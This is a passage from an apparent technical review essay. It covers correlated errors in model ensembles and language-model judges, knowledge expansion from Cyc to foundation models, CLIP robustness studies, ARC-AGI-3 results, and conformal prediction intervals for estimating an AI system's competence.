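| 3 | 10.4% | 13.1% |
| 5 | 5.8% | 11.0% |
| 11 | 1.2% | 10.0% |

A vote among many categories can do better than this if the wrong votes are split among several of them. Two classifiers that correctly name a mayfly outvote three that each give a different wrong name. The ensemble's accuracy therefore depends on whether its members give the same wrong answer, as well as on whether they err on the same cases.

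### Deep ensembles

*Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016) describes a simple way to build an ensemble of neural networks. The designer trains about five copies of one network on the same data, each with different random starting values and a different shuffling of the examples, and then averages their predicted probabilities. Many older methods make the members differ by training each on its own random sample of the data. Such a sample contains only about 63 percent of the distinct examples, and Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that using it made their networks worse.

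They tested ensembles of up to ten networks on ImageNet. They measured the error rate and the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the predicted probabilities and the truth (1 for the right category and 0 for the others), so a lower score is better.

| Networks | Top answer wrong | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22.2% | 0.317 |
| 2 | 20.5% | 0.294 |
| 5 | 19.1% | 0.280 |
| 10 | 18.7% | 0.275 |

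The Brier score should follow the variance formula, with one part that stays fixed and another that shrinks as $1/M$, where $M$ is the number of networks. The curve $0.2703 + 0.0467/M$ fits all ten published scores to within 0.001. It levels off at 0.270, so even an unlimited number of these networks would remove only about 15 percent of a single network's score. The rest of the score comes from errors the networks share and from ambiguous photographs.

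Lakshminarayanan and colleagues also trained networks on handwritten digits and tested them on letters. The ensemble spread its probability more evenly over the digits for letters than for digits, and this effect was stronger in larger ensembles. A more even spread can help flag unfamiliar inputs, but the networks' predictions agreed most on the letter I, which looks like a 1. Five insect classifiers would have the same weakness, since if one mistakes a twig for a stonefly, the others probably will too.

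### Ensembles under distribution shift

In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019), Ovadia, Nado and colleagues compared ensembles with several other methods on altered data. They distorted test photographs in 16 ways, such as blurring, at five strengths each. They measured accuracy and calibration, which is how closely a model's confidence matches its accuracy. A well-calibrated classifier is right about 80 percent of the time when its confidence is 80 percent.

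Every method got worse on both measures as the distortion increased. Ensembles of ten networks had the highest accuracy on distorted photographs and the best calibration under strong distortion, and five networks were enough for most of the benefit. Rescaling a single network's confidence to fit held-out examples, which needs less computation, worked well on ordinary photographs but much less well on heavily distorted ones. In a test on advertising data, however, a method that randomly switches off parts of a single network had a better Brier score than the ensembles once Ovadia and colleagues had scrambled more than 60 percent of the categorical values.

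In *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022) found that ensemble members' disagreement about unfamiliar inputs, the usual explanation for these results, adds little. Networks disagree more about shifted images, but each network is also less certain about them by itself. When individual networks were equally uncertain about familiar and shifted images, they disagreed nearly as much about one as the other. A designer who uses disagreement to detect unfamiliar inputs may therefore learn little more than a single network's uncertainty would reveal.

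They also compared an ensemble of four networks with one wider network. Both had a Brier score of 0.084 on the usual test photographs and 0.210 on a newer set that other researchers had collected in the same way. Both improved on a single small network for mostly the same photographs, and their gains on the usual test had a correlation of 0.81. Across a large collection of models, an ensemble was as accurate on shifted data as would be expected of a single model with the same accuracy on ordinary data. Ensembles that mixed different network designs did no better.

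This seems to conflict with an experiment in which Ovadia and colleagues doubled the number of filters in their networks and found no improvement under medium or strong distortion. Both results can hold if the doubled networks were still weaker than the ensemble on ordinary photographs. Abe and colleagues claim only that a well-chosen larger network can match an ensemble, and they acknowledge that finding one is not always easy. Using an ensemble is still a dependable way to improve on a neural network, but these experiments give no reason to expect special protection against unfamiliar conditions. The experiments do not cover ensembles of simpler models, such as the decision trees in a random forest.

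### Programs that different people wrote

Engineers had met the same problem in ordinary software. In N-version programming, several teams write separate programs from one specification, and the system takes a majority vote of their outputs. The expected gain in reliability depends on the assumption that separate teams make unrelated mistakes. However, separate teams can find the same parts of a problem difficult. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the assumption in a 1986 experiment and rejected it, because independently written programs failed on the same inputs more often than expected by chance.

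AI agents have made it much cheaper to write several versions of a program. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) reviews the evidence on whether this improves reliability. In an experiment by Ron and colleagues, a majority vote among three agent-written versions cut the average number of failures from about 387 to 131. In another, by Nogueira and colleagues, combining models improved reliability less than half as much as it would have if their errors had been independent. The choice of models mattered far more than the programming language or the prompt. A difference in vendor is weak evidence that two models' errors are independent, since vendors train on overlapping public text and sometimes build on the same underlying models.

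These results support using voting to remove some faults, but all the versions share any error in the specification, just as the solvers in a portfolio share any error in the formula.

### Language models that share mistakes

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two language models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. They used the published answers of hundreds of models to multiple-choice questions on two leaderboards:

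| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HuggingFace | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

On Helm, a Google model and a model from the company Writer chose the same wrong answer more than 99.8 percent of the time, though Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two.

Models from the same company shared more errors, but accuracy could matter more than company. On HELM, the agreement rate rose by about 2 percentage points when both models came from the same company, and by about 13.5 points when both were one standard deviation more accurate than average. A designer who picks the best model from each of three companies may therefore get less variety than expected.

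Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a different measure. Accurate models agree often simply because they are both right, so the measure subtracts the agreement that independent models of the same accuracy would have:

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}.$$

Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the observed agreement and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the agreement expected by chance. For example, two independent models that each answer 80 percent of four-option questions correctly would agree on about 65 percent of them. If two models with the same accuracy instead agree on 80 percent, $\kappa$ is about 0.42. The full measure also uses the probability each model gives to every option.

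Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with other developers' models in the same group. Models in the more accurate groups made more similar mistakes on both sets of questions. The trend was stronger in models trained to follow instructions, and a preliminary check suggested that changing the network's design might not be enough to reverse it.

Mistakes in the answer key could explain part of the trend. When the key is wrong, accurate models tend to choose the correct option, and the scoring counts this as a shared error. As a model's real errors disappear, these questions make up a growing share of its apparent errors. The chance rates in the table also assume that models are equally likely to choose any wrong option, which is seldom true. Both effects make the size of the correlation uncertain. But a wrong option that every model tends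 to choose is still a problem for voting, whatever the cause.

More recent measurements are consistent with this. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models missed a question, they chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. A vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent. The paper attributes the gap to shared errors, but weak models can also outvote a strong one when all votes count equally. The paper also reports that at least one model was right on 98.4 percent of the questions, but 15 random guessers would include a right answer on 98.7 percent of four-option questions.

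In forecasting, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found a correlation of 0.77 between the errors of different language models. By the variance formula, averaging three such models leaves $0.77 + 0.23/3 \approx 0.85$ of a single model's error variance, so the three are equivalent to about 1.18 independent forecasters. The paper gives 1.3, but that is the value for an unlimited number of models at this correlation.

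### When one model judges another

Shared errors also weaken the use of one language model to check another's answers. If both have learned the same false statement, the checker accepts it. Kim and colleagues found that a model acting as judge overestimated the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from its own company or family. It underestimated the accuracy of stronger models because it marked their right answers wrong on questions it got wrong itself.

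Goel and colleagues tested nine judges on answers to open questions. One judge from the Qwen family scored a small Qwen model at 71 percent and a larger Llama model at 67 percent, though on the multiple-choice version the Llama model got 51 percent right and the Qwen model 41 percent. All nine judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy. In the resampling example, a faulty checker accepted 5 percent of wrong answers. A judge that makes mistakes similar to those of the model it checks would accept a larger fraction, which lowers the highest accuracy that resampling can reach.

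The obvious remedy is to make models differ, but Goel and colleagues call it a "challenging open problem" to do this without harming a model's abilities. Mixing vendors helped somewhat in the software experiments, though much less than it would have if failures had been independent. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) uses learning theory to study which procedures can train several models so that they rarely all fail on the same case, and how far those procedures can go. This is the right goal, because five models can each be quite accurate and still all misjudge the same person, who then has no second chance.

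### From many techniques to many kinds of knowledge

Dietterich's own examples include more than copies of one network. He describes Watson, the IBM program that beat two champions of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, as a portfolio of more than 100 techniques. They analysed the question's language, found relevant sources, proposed answers, scored the evidence for each answer, and merged and ranked the results. One method of scoring evidence can make up for another's failure because the two may use different clues. This does not work between stages, because if no technique proposes the right answer, no ranking method can choose it.

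Dietterich then urges researchers to build systems that know the same thing in several ways, which he calls knowledge-level portfolios. Minsky gave the reason: "You don't really understand something if you only understand it one way." Minsky's example was an arch of toy blocks. In his 1970 doctoral work, Patrick Winston had written a program that learned the structure of an arch, two upright blocks with a third lying across them. Minsky pointed out that a child can also know an arch by its use, as something that makes you change hands when you push a toy car through it.

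The two descriptions fail in different cases. An inflatable arch at the finish of a race contains no blocks, but a giant pushing a car through it would still have to change hands. Dietterich applies the same test to the huge steel arch in St. Louis. Suppose a program uses both descriptions to recognize arches, and each is wrong on 20 percent of pictures. If the errors are independent, both are wrong on only 4 percent. They disagree on 32 percent, and the program can refer those pictures to a person. If half of each description's errors come from pictures that both get wrong for a shared reason, and the rest are independent, both are wrong on 11 percent and they disagree on 18 percent. The benefit therefore depends on low correlation between the errors, which two different kinds of knowledge are more likely to provide than two copies of a network with different random starting values.

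Dietterich also claims that a system learns better, and from less data, when it has several independent views of an object. In related work, Goel and colleagues trained stronger language models on labels from weaker ones, using 12 pairs of models and 15 tasks. Their average accuracy rose from 75.1 percent to 82.5 percent, above the weaker models' 79.2 percent. The stronger models gained more on tasks where the two models' mistakes had differed more. The correlation between the similarity of the mistakes and the gain was −0.85, though it fell to −0.35 after an adjustment for the difference in accuracy between the models. This supports the idea that a different view helps, but the views here were two models' predictions about the same text, not views of an object's structure and its use.

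### The cat on the chair

Dietterich's example of a system that lacked such understanding was a Berkeley program that captioned photographs. It captioned one picture "a black and white cat is sitting on a chair". The caption was correct, but the program had learned only which images people label with "cat" and "chair". It could not locate either object in the picture, so it had no information about their usual sizes. It added "sitting" because people often use that word in captions that mention cats and chairs.

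In his slides, Dietterich listed other things a person would understand about the cat: it has an owner who does not like it sitting there, it is keeping somebody off the chair and away from a book, it leaves hair behind, and it will soon be gone but will do the same thing again. He thought computers would need varied experience to acquire this kind of knowledge, including performing tasks, pursuing goals through conversation and dealing with other agents.

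A current model that accepts both text and images can discuss the owner, the hair and the book when asked. This is a large advance on the captioning program, but it is weak evidence that the model understands things in several ways. People have written a great deal about cats and furniture, and the training text may include Dietterich's address. The model could draw all these answers from one source of knowledge, and a gap in that source would then spoil several answers at once.

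The arch example suggests a better test. An experimenter could show a model pictures of unusual arches and ask separately about their structure and about what would happen to a hand pushing a car through them. A model that got each kind of question wrong on 20 percent of the pictures would get both wrong on about 4 percent if it had separate ways of knowing, but could get both wrong on as many as 20 percent if it relied on a single source. Ordinary accuracy scores cannot distinguish these cases because they do not record which failures occur together. For a model that controls a robot, the experimenter could replace the second question with the task itself.

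Two related Llama models in Kim and colleagues' data come close to providing such a test. One handled only text, and the other also accepted images. When both got a text question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 97 percent of the time. Learning to use images had apparently given the second model almost no new way of answering questions in words. But the questions contained no images, and vision may have been relevant to few of them. The second model was also built on a text model, so its developers may have left most of its knowledge of language unchanged. A model that learns from text, images and actions together from the start might make different mistakes, and the same comparison could show whether it does.

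## Expanding the model, from hand-built knowledge to foundation models

Dietterich's eighth idea was to give AI systems more knowledge of the world. A complete model is out of reach, but he thought existing systems failed mainly because their models contained almost nothing. The insect classifier, for example, had no concept of a leaf. He ended the article by quoting a 1982 lecture by Herbert Simon, one of AI's founders: "on the average, and in the long run, more knowledge is better than less".

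### Cyc, NELL and knowledge graphs

Doug Lenat began the Cyc project in 1984 to give computers common sense. His staff wrote everyday facts and rules in a logical language, for example that a person who stands in the rain without shelter gets wet, and a program drew conclusions from them. Dietterich credits Cyc with some interesting applications and insights and mentions that a company called Lucid had licensed it. But most other AI systems did not come to rely on Cyc for knowledge. Writing facts by hand is slow. At five minutes each, a million facts would take one person about 42 working years.

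NELL, the Never-Ending Language Learner, avoided most of that labour by reading the web. Tom Mitchell's group at Carnegie Mellon University gave it some categories and a few examples of each. It learned patterns from phrases like "cities such as Portland", used them to find more cities, and then used those cities to find more patterns. NIST, the American standards institute, ran a competition for programs that build knowledge bases in this way. Mitchell's group published an account of NELL in 2018. Research on broad knowledge has since moved largely to neural networks trained on text.

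Knowledge graphs have lasted better. They store objects and the relationships between them, such as a city and the state it belongs to. By the time of the address, Google's contained millions of both, and Microsoft, Yandex, LinkedIn and Baidu had built similar ones. Search engines still use them to answer simple factual questions. They are best at facts that people look up, so a graph might list a car's manufacturer and engine size but not what happens when a potato is in its tail pipe.

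### How one wrong fact spreads

Dietterich warned that anything added to a model may be wrong, and that inference can then spread the error. Anglers call some of their lures mayflies, and may write online that a mayfly consists of feathers and thread. A program that reads this could record that mayflies have feathers. If it also has the correct rule that every living animal with feathers is a bird, it will conclude that mayflies are birds and therefore have beaks and warm blood.

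A larger model can therefore be less useful than a smaller one. Suppose a small knowledge base contains only true facts, answers 60 of 100 questions correctly and leaves the rest unanswered. An expanded version answers all 100, but each answer depends on ten facts, each with a 95 percent chance of being true. If the errors are independent, the chance that all ten are true is $0.95^{10} \approx 0.60$. The expanded version gives about 60 reliable answers, the same as the small one, but adds about 40 unreliable ones.

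Dietterich's remedy is to test the model continually. He admired web search for this, because its millions of queries a day help engineers find and remove errors. But testing through use works best for facts that many people look up. If one in 1,000 people who see a false statement reports it, a statement with 10,000 readers a day gets about ten reports a day, while one with a single reader a week gets its first report after about 19 years. That delay is acceptable in a search engine, where most errors do little harm, but a self-driving car's errors need to be found before people use it.

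### Dietterich's view of foundation models in 2024

By his 2024 talk, Dietterich was looking to foundation models for broad knowledge. In his four-region scheme, he thought a foundation model's modelled universe was nearly identical to the known universe, which is everything the designer knows about. He called the improvement in learned features "revolutionary". Developers achieve it by training on all the data they can find, including synthetic data and copies of images altered with rotations or simulated snow and rain. He expected these features to help systems detect and diagnose anomalies and consider more context when judging a situation. The one reservation on his slide was that the learned knowledge "may be unreliable".

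The match is looser than Dietterich's drawing suggests. A model trained on the web can correctly answer questions about towns and insects its designers have never heard of. It can also be wrong about things they know well, because a model with the features to represent something may still represent it inaccurately.

His reservation repeats the address's warning, but errors are harder to correct in a neural network. An engineer who finds the feathered mayfly in a knowledge graph can delete the entry and everything derived from it. A neural network has no such entry, so its developers can only train it further on the correct answer. That may change other answers, so they have to test it again.

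### What broad training did for image recognition

Image classifiers provided an early test of whether broader training makes a system more robust. CLIP, which OpenAI introduced in 2021, learned from 400 million images and the text that appeared with them on the web. Training adjusts its image network and text network so that each image matches its own caption better than the others. To classify a photograph, a user writes a caption for each category, and CLIP picks the closest. This is called zero-shot classification because CLIP needs no labelled training examples for the task.

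Models that do better on ImageNet usually do better on altered versions of it too, so a fair comparison has to allow for ordinary accuracy. Researchers use a measure called effective robustness,

$$\rho(f) = \text{acc}_{\text{shifted}}(f) - \beta\big(\text{acc}_{\text{ImageNet}}(f)\big),$$

where $\beta$ gives the usual accuracy on the shifted data for a standard model with the same ImageNet score. Most ImageNet models lose 12 percentage points on ImageNetV2, a newer collection of similar photographs, while CLIP models lose 6. If a standard model and a CLIP model both start at 75 percent, they fall to 63 and 69 percent, and CLIP's effective robustness is 6 points. Across several such tests, *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), the paper that introduced CLIP, reports that zero-shot classification closed up to 75 percent of the gap between ordinary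 and shifted accuracy. The benefit almost disappeared when CLIP's developers trained it fully on ImageNet's labels.

Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, investigated the cause of CLIP's robustness. They recovered the original titles, descriptions and tags of 463,622 ImageNet photographs, then trained networks on the photographs with either this text or the usual category labels. The text did not make the networks more robust. Earlier work had ruled out dataset size alone by showing that training on a random part of a dataset lowers accuracy but leaves effective robustness the same. They concluded that the main cause was the greater diversity of CLIP's training images. *Interpreting CLIP* (2023) supports this, reporting that CLIP models trained on ImageNet photographs with captions typically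 lost more than half their accuracy on shifted data.

### Test images that were not new

CLIP's training data came from so much of the web that it could have included the kinds of images that the tests treated as unfamiliar. In an early check, *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023) removed the training images most similar to the test images and found that CLIP's accuracy hardly fell.

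Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, found a gap in that check. It had removed close matches to the test images but left many others in the same style. At least 6.4 percent of the remaining images were renditions, such as drawings, paintings and clip art. They therefore trained a classifier to separate renditions from photographs, and used it to assemble training sets of 57 million images each:

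| Training images | Accuracy on photographs | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 36.9% | 22.0% |
| 44 million photographs, 13 million renditions | 37.3% | 40.5% |
| Random sample of web images | 37.6% | 40.7% |

Without renditions in its training data, CLIP lost almost half its accuracy on them. Its accuracy fell further, to 17.8 percent, when Mayilvahanan and colleagues removed images of the wrong style from the tests. The gap between this model and web-trained models stayed about the same from 4 million training images to 57 million, so adding photographs did not close it. The researchers concluded that training on web data "merely creates the illusion" of generalizing to new kinds of data.

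Whether this is a failure depends on what the training was for. A user who wants CLIP to recognize a drawing benefits equally whether it generalized from photographs or learned from other drawings. Expanding the model in Dietterich's sense means adding drawings to what it covers, and broad training did that. But such training gives much less protection against styles it did not cover. *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) similarly found that CLIP generally did not improve on standard models except under natural shifts.

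### Distortions made to be unfamiliar

Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, tried to restore the novelty by inventing distortions that are rare even on the web. Older tests used blur and noise, which web images already contain. The new ones included replacing small tiles of a photograph with other pictures of similar colour, and covering it with stickers. Li and colleagues tested 58 vision models on photographs from 16 broad categories. They also trained one large CLIP-based network on more than 336,000 images with the same distortions, to see how much information the distortions left intact:

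| Distortion | Accuracy before this training | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.8% | 99.2% |
| Checkerboard of light and dark | 88.2% | 97.8% |
| Digital glitches | 69.8% | 96.8% |
| Overlaid shapes | 64.4% | 89.8% |
| Bent vertical lines | 51.2% | 93.6% |
| Mosaic of other pictures | 45.2% | 80.6% |
| Stickers | 24.6% | 67.4% |

The distorted images still contained enough information for much better results, but the network could use it only after training on distorted images. The averages are low partly because Li and colleagues deliberately made the strongest level of each distortion so hard that either people or a contemporary vision model did no better than chance.

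People also found the pictures hard. Li and colleagues showed them to 19 students for 2.5 seconds per picture. The best models beat the best student by a wide margin on stickers, shapes and the checkerboard, and roughly matched the best student on the other three distortions. But people beat every model on the strongest vertical lines.

This result is more encouraging than the experiment with renditions, but the two are compatible, because a network can do better than a student on unfamiliar kinds of pictures and still lose most of the accuracy it has on ordinary ones. Mayilvahanan and colleagues measured how much a model gains from having seen a style before, while Li and colleagues compared the best of many models with people who had also rarely seen such pictures.

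### Learning an unfamiliar game

ARC-AGI-3, a test that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, requires more than putting a label on a strange picture. A system enters a simple turn-based game without instructions and has to discover the controls, the rules and the goal by acting. People with no preparation have solved all 135 games. As The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains, the score depends on how many actions the system needs:

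$$\text{level score} = \min\left(1,\ \left(\frac{\text{human actions}}{\text{AI actions}}\right)^2\right).$$

A system that needs 100 actions where the human standard is 10 gets 1 percent for the level, so a low score can mean that it solved the level slowly. At the release, the best model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, scored 0.37 percent. Scores on the standard setup then rose quickly:

| Model | Score |
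|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview (March) | 0.37% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 (July) | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% |

In *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, a commentary on the 7.8 percent result, Alberto noted that the score was high for an AI model but low compared with people's scores. He thought models would solve the whole test by the end of the year if the trend continued.

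Part of the rise depends on the harness, the software that connects a model to the game. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the standard harness lets the model keep only the notes it chooses to write. A second harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories, and Astra scored 99.9 percent with it. OpenAI had argued for such settings in July. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that they raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score to 38.3 percent. François Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize, accepts general-purpose settings that any customer can use but rejects harnesses with knowledge of the test. This distinction is sensible, because with a harness hand-built for one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1 percent on that game and 0 percent on an unfamiliar one.

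Astra's methods resemble the eighth idea on a small scale, because it expanded a model of a single maze game and tested each addition. A different harness let it run its own code in that game, and it first wrote a program to navigate the maze. It then added combat rules and a model of the moving patrols, and wrote another program to check its predictions against what happened.

As in the CLIP tests, the training data may have resembled the test. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* points out that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public, so it could have trained the model on similar puzzles without using the test's own games. On Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, Opus 5 improved over Opus 4.8 much less than on ARC-AGI-3, and it did worse than Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way.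 Ning thinks this pattern is consistent with training on similar games, but the Witness results don't show what data Anthropic used. Astra could have had the same advantage, which would make its score weaker evidence of how it would do on wholly different kinds of games.

Even a perfect score would leave much of Dietterich's problem unsolved. ARC Prize acknowledges that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world, and does not claim that Astra has general intelligence. A player also knows from the start that the game is unfamiliar and can learn from harmless mistakes, but a Onewheel rider appears without warning on an ordinary street, where a mistake can injure someone. The test gives no credit for recognizing ignorance and stopping, so a high score does not show that a system can do this.

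Results on longer and less tidy tasks are much lower. Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi*, a Turkish news report, describes a test that the research firm SemiAnalysis announced in November 2026. The test covers 11 fields, including law, finance and chip design, and allows up to eight hours for each task. Claude Opus 5.5 led with 12 percent, and Astra scored 9.6 percent. Safety filters lowered both scores, and Astra would have come first without the three fields where the filters intervened. But filters do not explain the results in law, where every model scored zero. The report gives no human score, so the low figures may partly reflect very hard tasks.

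### Whether scale has fulfilled the idea

Training larger models on more data has largely fulfilled the part of the eighth idea that concerns breadth. Dietterich cited programs that learn from the web, so he foresaw the source of the knowledge, but those programs stored it as explicit facts and relationships. Foundation models instead acquire knowledge by learning to predict text or match captions to images. Dietterich also argued that a very complex model would need an enormous amount of training data, and the web turned out to contain enough for a model far broader than any he described. A current language model can explain why a potato in a tail pipe matters, although it may have learned this from writing about AI, where the example is common.

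The idea also requires keeping the expanded model correct, and how to do that is much less settled. Developers can test a foundation model on millions of questions, but they cannot check its knowledge one statement at a time, as they could with Cyc. A broad model also still needs Dietterich's other defences, because training data can include a new object only after somebody has recorded it.

Broadening a model can even make its anomaly detector harder to use. Suppose a detector flags every novel input but also 5 percent of familiar ones. If one input in 20 is novel, about half of its alarms are correct. If a broader model leaves only one input in 2,000 novel, the detector raises about 100 false alarms for each correct one. Operators would soon learn to ignore it, unless the broader model's better features also reduced false alarms, as Dietterich hopes they will.

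## Systems that model their own competence

Operators mainly want to know whether a system will do its job. A competence model estimates this directly, whereas an anomaly detector only identifies unusual inputs.

Dietterich's address contains two parts of this idea but doesn't connect them. He asked for ways to detect an inadequate model before it leads to a harmful action, and he credited SAT solvers with the ability to detect when they have succeeded. A solver can do this only after it has finished, but a surgical robot would need an estimate of its competence before the first cut.

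By 2019, competence models had become his main interest. He told Neumann that an AI system on a team should model the expertise of every member, including itself, so that the team can give each decision to the member best able to make it. In 2021 he presented a method for one part of the problem, predicting a system's behavior before anyone switches it on. The method builds on conformal prediction, which uses a record of past errors to calculate a range for the next outcome.

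### Conformal prediction with 99 past errors

Suppose a robot predicts how long it will take to fetch breakfast from a cafeteria. Its owner has records of 99 earlier trips that weren't used to train the predictor. The owner calculates the gap between the predicted and actual time for each trip, then sorts the gaps from smallest to largest. For a 90 percent target, the 90th smallest gap is the margin on either side of a new prediction. If that gap is 6 minutes and the robot predicts 20 minutes for today's trip, the interval is 14 to 26 minutes.

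This works by counting. Today's error and the 99 old ones make 100 numbers. If today's trip resembles the earlier ones, its error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, so it has a 90 percent chance of being no larger than the 90th smallest of the old errors. With $n$ past errors and a permitted error rate of $\delta$, the interval uses the error at position

$$\lceil (1-\delta)(n+1) \rceil.$$

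A stricter target needs more data. For a 99 percent target, the owner would have to use the largest of the 99 errors, and a 99.9 percent target would require at least 999 trips.

The argument does not require the predictor to be accurate. One that always predicts "20 minutes" also achieves 90 percent coverage, though its intervals will probably be wider. *The ML uncertainty revolution is … now?*, a sceptical post on a statistics blog, makes the related point that the usefulness of conformal prediction "still depends heavily on certain choices".

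The argument requires the new case to resemble the old ones. The cases must be what statisticians call exchangeable, meaning that shuffling their order would not change their probabilities. If the 99 trips took place in summer and today it is snowing, today's error is likely to rank high and the calculation fails.

Bian and Barber (2023) point out in *Training-conditional coverage for distribution-free predictive inference* that the 90 percent is also an average over all the sets of 99 trips the owner might have recorded. The owner has only one set, and its 90th smallest error may be too small. Under the binomial distribution, about 46 percent of such sets give an interval whose true coverage is below 90 percent. Using the 94th smallest error instead reduces that chance to about 6 percent but widens the interval.

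### Intervals for a whole run

Dietterich and Hostetler (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Intervals for Markov Decision Process Trajectories*, extended the method from a single number to everything a policy does in a Markov decision process. They describe behaviour at each step by a number, such as the total reward so far. Before the run starts, their method gives a lower and an upper limit for every step, and a 90 percent target means that 90 percent of runs should stay within the limits from beginning to end. It works as follows:

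1. Engineers run the policy many times from random starting states and record its behaviour.
2. They use some of the runs for quantile regression. Ordinary regression predicts an average outcome, while quantile regression predicts the value that a chosen fraction of outcomes will fall below. A low and a high quantile for each step form a band that depends on the starting state $s_0$.
3. For each remaining run $i$, they measure how far it goes outside the band at each step $t$. This exceedance, $x_{i,t}$, is 0 when the run is inside.
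4. They divide each exceedance by $\hat\sigma_t$, the standard deviation of exceedances at that step, which they estimate from a separate group of runs. The largest result is the run's score, $c_i = \max_t x_{i,t}/\hat\sigma_t$.
5. They sort the scores and take the one at the usual conformal position, $\beta$. They then widen the band at every step:

$$lo_t = q_{lo,t}(s_0) - \beta\hat\sigma_t, \qquad hi_t = q_{hi,t}(s_0) + \beta\hat\sigma_t.$$

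For example, suppose $\hat\sigma_t$ is 2 at step 10 and 5 at step 40, and a run leaves the band by 1 at step 10 and by 4 at step 40. The scaled exceedances are 0.5 and 0.8, so the run's score is 0.8. If $\beta$ is 1.2, the method widens the band by 2.4 at step 10 and by 6 at step 40.

Taking the largest exceedance gives the engineers one number per run, which they can rank as the robot's owner ranked the errors. They could instead calculate a separate interval for each step and divide the permitted errors among the steps. With 50 steps and a 10 percent error rate, each step could fail only 0.2 percent of the time, and meeting that limit requires at least 499 calibration runs. Separate intervals are also wider than necessary when errors tend to occur together. In a simulation with ten strongly correlated numbers and an 80 percent target, they were 33 percent wider than the joint intervals.

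### The coverage tests

Dietterich and Hostetler tested the method on two simulated problems. In the first, a manager with a limited budget fights tamarisk, an invasive tree, in a river network of seven segments over 50 time steps. In the second, a Blue army fights a Red army in the video game StarCraft 2. Red receives an unknown number of reinforcements partway through, so the outcome is hard to predict from the starting state.

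Each problem has 16 cases, combining four data sizes (250, 500, 1,000 and 2,000 runs) with four permitted error rates (20, 10, 5 and 1 percent). In each case, the researchers measured coverage on 5,000 new runs. A method met the target if an upper 99 percent confidence bound on its coverage was above the target, so it failed only when it fell short by more than chance could easily explain. With a 90 percent target, a measured coverage of a little over 89 percent would pass.

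Dietterich's 2021 talk and the 2022 paper give these counts of cases that met the target:

| Method | Tamarisk, 2021 and 2022 | StarCraft, 2021 | StarCraft, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantile regression alone | 0 of 16 | 2 of 16 | 0 of 16 |
| With the conformal correction | 16 of 16 | 5 of 16 | 6 of 16 |
| With the correction and a safety margin | 16 of 16 | 14 of 16 | 16 of 16 |

The talk labels the middle row "Strict". According to the companion slides, Dietterich and Hostetler's *Reinforcement Learning Prediction Intervals with Guaranteed Fidelity*, that row uses the plain conformal position, and the last row uses an upper confidence bound on that value, much like choosing the 94th error instead of the 90th.

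The middle row shows that the plain method missed the target in most of the StarCraft cases, even though the theorem covers it. This is consistent with the theorem, which guarantees the right coverage only on average over calibration sets, while these tests measured the coverage from particular sets. The safety margin fixed the problem, but Dietterich and Hostetler describe it as a heuristic.

A valid interval can also be too wide to be of much use. In one StarCraft battle, Blue started with six units and Red with five. Blue's score rose by one point for each Red unit destroyed and fell by one for each Blue unit destroyed. The 90 percent interval for Blue's final score ran from about −6 to +12, which covers outcomes from the loss of Blue's whole army to a clear victory.

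### Raising an alarm during the run

The intervals depend only on the starting state, so they do not change as a run goes wrong. In one tamarisk run, native trees died and repeated attempts to remove the invader failed. These setbacks pushed the cost outside the interval at step 6, but a manager would have wanted a warning before then.

*Will My Robot Achieve My Goals?* (Guyer and Dietterich, 2022) describes a system in which the user sets an acceptable range for the final result, and the system estimates at each step the probability of ending within it. If the probability falls below a threshold such as 99 percent, the system alerts the user, who may still have time to send reinforcements or find more money. Guyer and Dietterich call this an "autonomy contract".

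The estimate starts from a learned model and corrects it with past runs. Suppose the model gives an 80 percent probability that the final cost will stay within budget. The engineers look up 99 calibration runs and count how many ended below the level to which the model had given 80 percent. If the model were accurate, about 79 would have done so. If only 70 did, the corrected probability is

$$\frac{70}{99+1} + \frac{1}{2(99+1)} = 0.705.$$

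In experiments on the same two problems, the corrected probabilities were well calibrated. The correction depends on new runs resembling the calibration runs, so the 99 percent threshold does not protect against kinds of failure absent from those runs.

### An average, not a promise about each case

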